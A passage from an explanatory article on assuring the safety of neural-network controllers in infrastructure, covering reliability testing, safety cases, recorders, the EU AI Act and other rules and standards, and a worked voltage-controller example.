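To support these figures, engineers need 3,000 hours with the controller, 30,000 trials of the shut-off and 300 checks of the pipe, all without a failure. That is a lot of work, but it is feasible, unlike a test of 3 billion hours. Each of the three limits holds with 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. A system can therefore meet a target that its learned component misses by a factor of a million.

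A shared cause of failure would make this calculation wrong, as it would for any set of backups. A very cold night could stiffen the shut-off valve, fill the overflow pipe with ice and take the controller outside the conditions it was trained on. If such a night makes all three layers fail once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years, the tank overflows a thousand times more often than calculated. Testing each layer in mild weather would not reveal this. Engineers have to look for shared causes by checking what the layers have in common, such as a power supply, a sensor, a maintenance crew or the weather.

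### Recorders

After an accident, investigators need to know what the controller measured and did. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and most new cars in the United States have an event data recorder that stores speed, braking and other data from the seconds before a crash. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots should carry a similar recorder.

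The record for a learned controller should include its inputs and outputs, the exact version of the model, and any action by a safeguard. The network on the laboratory tank would generate 43,200 short entries a day, which take up just over a megabyte. A car with several cameras produces far more data, so engineers have to choose what to keep.

A good record lets engineers rerun the same version of the controller on the same inputs, then change one input at a time until the decision changes. They cannot do this with a human operator. These tests do not explain how the network works, but they can show whether an error was isolated or would occur across a range of conditions. Engineers need the exact version because another could respond differently to the same inputs.

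Outsiders also need to know how much a system has been used. The IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because they had no mileage for other companies. They also had to read crash descriptions by hand, a method their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as fleets grow. The National Academies committee would require companies to report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, as airlines do.

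### The safety case and its critics

A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the storage tank with the 10-metre limit and a learned controller, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The valve shuts within half a minute | Staff time it every month | The valve stiffens between tests |
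| The gauge is right to within 0.2 metres | Comparison with a flow meter | The gauge sticks and nobody acts on the mismatch |
| The monitor shuts the valve at 8.6 metres | A proof about a short program | A manager raises the limit |
| The level rises by at most 2 metres a minute | The pump's maximum flow | Someone installs a larger pump |

The neural network does not appear in any of these claims. A driverless car's safety case has to cover its networks, because no simple monitor can decide whether a lane is closed. Waymo says it bases its claim to be safe enough on its safety case and its approval process for each release, and uses the crash record as a later check. Yet the approval process let cars back onto freeways in July, and they drove into closures again in the autumn.

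In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will find it. She recommends that they instead look for ways it could be dangerous.

In September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft from Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record made them less likely to look for the fault.

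Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". A written argument at least gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge, which a list of passed tests does not. The table's column of defeaters is one way to include Leveson's objection in the document, especially if someone who gains nothing from approval fills it in. For a learned controller, that person should start with the conditions missing from the training data, where a good record is least informative.

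## What do laws and standards require of learned control systems?

A rule can require that people understand a controller, that its behaviour stay within limits, or that a person approve its actions or be able to stop them. As of December 2026, most rules for learned controllers rely on limits and human oversight. The understanding they require is usually knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, not of how a network reaches its decisions. The most detailed law, the European Union's AI Act, will not apply to controllers in infrastructure for another year, and many of the other rules are voluntary.

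### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A separate provision covers safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and pressure vessels.

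The infrastructure duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, therefore postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and the duties for products to 2 August 2028. A system already in service by the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

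The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. It now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and those whose failure would endanger them. Software used only to improve performance or efficiency is excluded unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor can't avoid the duties merely by describing a controller as energy-saving software.

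The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the new definition took effect, are narrower. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft counts a system as high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and the government has designated the company using it as a critical entity. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. The guidelines will not bind the courts. The Florence School of Regulation, in *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, expected the final version by the end of 2026.

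The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page shows how hard it is to decide which systems are high-risk. It classes AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts electricity demand. AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability is high-risk, but the same page puts AI that looks for anomalies for an operator to check out of scope. Forecasts of grid imbalances are also out of scope, even though the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. Several of these exclusions rest partly on a person making the final decision, yet the law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft as meaning that human involvement does not affect classification.

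Chemical plants are not on the Annex III list, so a copy of the Yokkaichi controller in Europe would be high-risk only if it were a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, and that product needed an outside assessment.

### What the Act requires of oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight. Providers, the companies that develop or sell a high-risk system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

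- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't require people to approve each action. Remote biometric identification is the only case where it requires people to confirm a result before acting on it, and two people must usually do so. The article also doesn't require anyone to know how a network computes its output. It requires an idea of what the system is likely to do and when that would be dangerous, as does the weak form of the premise about working models.

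Other articles require automatic logs, a risk management process, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, which backup or fail-safe plans can help provide. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, such as being refused a loan by a high-risk system, but it exempts critical infrastructure, so someone whose power went out cannot use that right.

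### Aviation, industrial safety and nuclear power

Aviation has its own regulators, and most of the AI Act does not apply to it directly. When the European Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements into account. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They build on a 2024 concept paper that sorts systems by how people and AI share the work:

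- Level 1: the AI assists a person, who makes the decisions.
- Level 2: a person and the AI work as a team, and the AI may carry out some decisions under supervision.
- Level 3: the AI acts with little or no human supervision.

By analogy, TenneT's GridOptions would be at level 1, and a controller that operates grid equipment under an operator's supervision would be at about level 2. The November proposal covers only the first two levels. EASA's approach combines all three kinds of requirement. Developers must document how they selected data and trained the model, the system must detect when it leaves its operating domain, and users must get explanations suited to their task and the time they have. The 2024 paper left reinforcement learning for later, so it offers little help in certifying a controller trained that way.

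The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. It describes how to develop a learned component and what evidence to give the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its plans in a 2024 roadmap, which creates no new requirements. The roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service.

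IEC 61508 is the main general standard for safety electronics and software in industry. Its 2010 edition defines four safety levels and advises against using AI to correct faults at any but the lowest. A technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), is less restrictive. It classifies AI by whether existing safety standards can be applied to the technology, perhaps with additional methods, or no adequate methods exist. It also considers whether the AI carries out a safety function, affects one indirectly, or is separated well enough that it cannot interfere with one. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to succeed it and add requirements, was still a draft in 2025.

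Nuclear regulators from Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. Their main advice is to match safeguards to the consequences if the AI fails and to how much autonomy it has. The paper is not binding. It relies heavily on established nuclear practice, such as using backups that do not share the AI's weaknesses.

### Control rooms

The closest thing to international guidance for control rooms is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary, and advises companies to:

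- limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control
- log the AI's inputs and outputs
- learn in which conditions the AI fails, and how its false alarms compare with the number of real faults
- train staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses

CISA and its partners encourage companies to try interpretable models and explanation tools, but call it an "open question" whether such tools are adequate for operational technology. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". An assistant that summarises alarms seems compatible with this advice, but one that suggests how to respond to them comes close to making safety decisions.

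Grid reliability rules generally regulate how the grid performs and who is responsible for it. The mandatory standards of NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, require certified operators in real-time control positions and make transmission operators responsible for keeping voltage within limits. These duties apply whatever software the operators use. European system operation rules also set voltage ranges, with a normal range of 360 to 420 kilovolts for most of continental Europe's 400-kilovolt network.

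China's economic planning agency and energy regulator issued the country's main policy on AI in energy in September 2025. It is mostly a plan for adoption. Its targets for 2027 include using at least five specialised large models in the grid, power generation and other energy industries, and finding a hundred typical uses. Safety is a general aim of the policy, so it is hard to compare with a law that sets duties for a particular controller.

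### California's attempt to require approval

In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a much stricter rule, SB 833. It would have required people to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve any action before the AI carried it out, according to the Office of Senator McNerney. The bill would have applied to state agencies that run or oversee such infrastructure. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) records, but it stalled in the Assembly.

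McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, which covered electric and gas utilities. The original version would have required that qualified staff be able to override an automated system and that people approve its use in certain circumstances, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026). A later version would have had the state's utilities commission write the standards, including rules on human review, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1011* analysis. Labour unions sponsored the bill, several of which represent utility workers, and its title mentioned protecting the workforce as well as safety. The bill went to the inactive file at McNerney's request on 28 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), so California has neither rule. The second bill had moved from requiring approval of every action to requiring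 review of some, which is easier to apply to fast equipment.

The table compares what each rule or proposal asks for.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Understanding | Bounded behaviour | A person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; infrastructure duties start in December 2027 | Capacities and limitations; logs | Robustness, which fail-safe plans can support | Able to override and stop |
| EASA specifications | Proposed in November 2025 | Explanations suited to the user; records of training | Monitoring of the operating domain | Role depends on the level |
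| SAE/EUROCAE process standard | Draft in 2025 | Records of data and training | Evidence that the component meets its requirements | Not its main subject |
| FAA roadmap | Plan published in 2024 | No set method | Evidence of safety, with separate treatment of systems that keep learning | People stay responsible |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary standard; 2010 edition | Requirements traced through the design | Limits on dangerous failures | Not its main safeguard |
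| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance published in 2024 | One property to assess | Separate safety functions | One property to assess |
| Nuclear regulators' paper | Guidance published in 2024 | Documented evidence | Backups and containment of failures | Role matched to the AI's autonomy |
| CISA principles | Voluntary; December 2025 | Encouraged, but adequacy uncertain | Thresholds and fallback | In the loop for active control |
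| NERC standards | Mandatory in North America | Nothing specific to AI | Voltage and other operating limits | Certified operators |
| California SB 833 | Stalled | Enough to review a proposed action | Not its main safeguard | Approves every action |
| California SB 1011 | Inactive since May 2026 | Enough to review some uses | Left largely to the commission | Can override; approves in some cases |
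| China's AI and energy plan | Policy issued in 2025 | Not a headline target | A general aim | Not a headline target |

### A voltage controller under the AI Act

Suppose a European grid company, designated as a critical entity, wants to use a neural network to control voltage on its 400-kilovolt lines. The vendor trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Every ten seconds, the network reads the voltage at 200 substations and can then switch reactors on or off and change the voltage targets of power stations. The company hopes to reduce energy losses and react faster than its operators can.

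The company first has to find out whether the controller is high-risk. The Commission's electricity examples don't include a voltage controller. The Iberian blackout began with rising voltage, so a failure of the controller could clearly endanger people. It should therefore count as a safety component under the new definition, even if the vendor describes it as a way of reducing losses. A company could still argue otherwise from the narrower draft guidelines.

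Whether the duties apply also depends on their start date. If the vendor put the first unit of this model into service in November 2027, the duties would apply only after a significant change in design. It is unclear whether retraining the network on a year of new data would be such a change. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the change was foreseen in the original conformity assessment, but a system that predates the duties may never have had that assessment.

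If the duties do apply, the vendor can meet some of them easily. A log of 200 voltages every ten seconds takes up about 7 megabytes a day if each reading needs four bytes. Other duties are harder to meet, or to measure:

The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number. The vendor might report that voltages stay in range 99.99% of the time, which still leaves them out of range for about 53 minutes a year. The final collapse of the Iberian grid took less than two minutes. The percentage doesn't show whether the 53 minutes would be scattered and harmless or would come together on a day when the grid was already weak.

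To test whether oversight is effective, the company could plant faults in a simulator and count how many its operators catch. If they caught eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would be about 44% to 97%. More trials would narrow that range, but the Act doesn't specify what rate would be good enough.

**Correct interpretation.** The vendor can supply an explanation tool, but there is no agreed test of whether its explanations both accurately reflect how the network works and help operators make better decisions.

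A stop button has to bring a learned control system to a halt in a safe state. A power grid cannot stop running, so the button has to start a conventional controller, and engineers have to show that this controller can take over from whatever state the grid is in when the learned controller stops.

The vendor would normally judge all this itself, because the Act does not require an outside body to assess safety components of critical infrastructure. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" and "effectively" into requirements a company can test. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that standards will settle all the difficult judgements the Act leaves open.

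A rule like SB 833 would avoid most of these questions by requiring a person to approve each action. But the network makes 360 decisions an hour, so even if only one in ten changed anything, the operator would have to approve an action every 100 seconds and would have no time for other work.

### The same controller under a technical standard

IEC 61508 is not written specifically for grids, but it shows what a stricter engineering test involves. Suppose the company wants the network itself to prevent dangerous voltages. For a safety function that works continuously, even the lowest of the standard's four levels allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from operation alone would take

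3 × 100,000 = 300,000 hours, or about 34 years

without a dangerous failure, and with the same version of the network throughout.

The standard does not normally require such a test for software. It treats a software fault as a design error and calls for methods that prevent or find these errors, such as tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. The network has no line of code for "do not disconnect a reactor when voltage is rising", so engineers cannot trace that requirement to specific code. TR 5469 lets them look for other methods, but if they find none that are adequate, the network belongs in the report's most difficult class and should not carry out the safety function.

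The company can instead give that function to a simple limiter, which blocks any action that would take the predicted voltage above 420 kilovolts and switches in a reactor if the measured voltage gets too close to that limit. The network then affects safety only indirectly. This approach, called runtime assurance, lets the company apply the standard to a device that engineers can read and test.

How often the limiter has to act still depends on the network. If it has to act no more than once a year, the standard judges it by how often it fails when needed, and the lowest level allows up to one failure in ten. If it has to act more often, the standard limits its failures per hour instead. The company can estimate in simulation how often the limiter will be needed and count the actual occasions in service, but a retrained network might trigger it every week. The limiter would then have to meet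 the hourly requirement, even though only the network had changed.

### Do oversight duties shift the blame?

Critics object that requiring human oversight gives a company someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that the operator of an automated system, despite having had little control over what happened, may similarly absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers.

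The Tempe crash fits this description in part. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was partly to blame, but investigators had also faulted Uber.

An operator in a control room could approve the network's action and lose a line a minute later. The log would show the operator's name next to the decision, but it might not show that the explanation on the screen was wrong or that the operator had approved 200 harmless actions that day.

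Regulators can reply that they put the legal duties on companies. Under the AI Act, the provider must make effective oversight possible, and the deployer, the company that uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. CISA and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", but they address their advice to the companies that own and operate infrastructure. They want these companies to settle responsibilities before an accident. The FAA warns in its roadmap against treating AI as a person, partly because that could obscure the responsibility of the people who design and use it.

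Laux and Ruschemeier find a weakness in how the EU divides these duties. The provider has to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer's site, where workload and management also affect it. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a court often couldn't establish that an operator relied too much on the machine without knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the provider and deployer both have to keep up with it. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself. Ben Green goes further and proposes that an organisation be required to show that oversight works before relying on it. The results of the planted-fault tests would then be part of the case for installing the voltage controller, and a poor result would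 be evidence against the design before any operator could be blamed.

The AI Act does not settle who pays for damage. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI, but a revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product is defective if a defect is likely and the product's complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove one, so opacity can count against the manufacturer. The directive would not help the grid company recover the cost of its own damaged equipment. The Florence School of Regulation points out that such claims depend on national law, which differs between countries. The company would therefore do well to agree with the vendor in advance who pays if the network damages a transformer.
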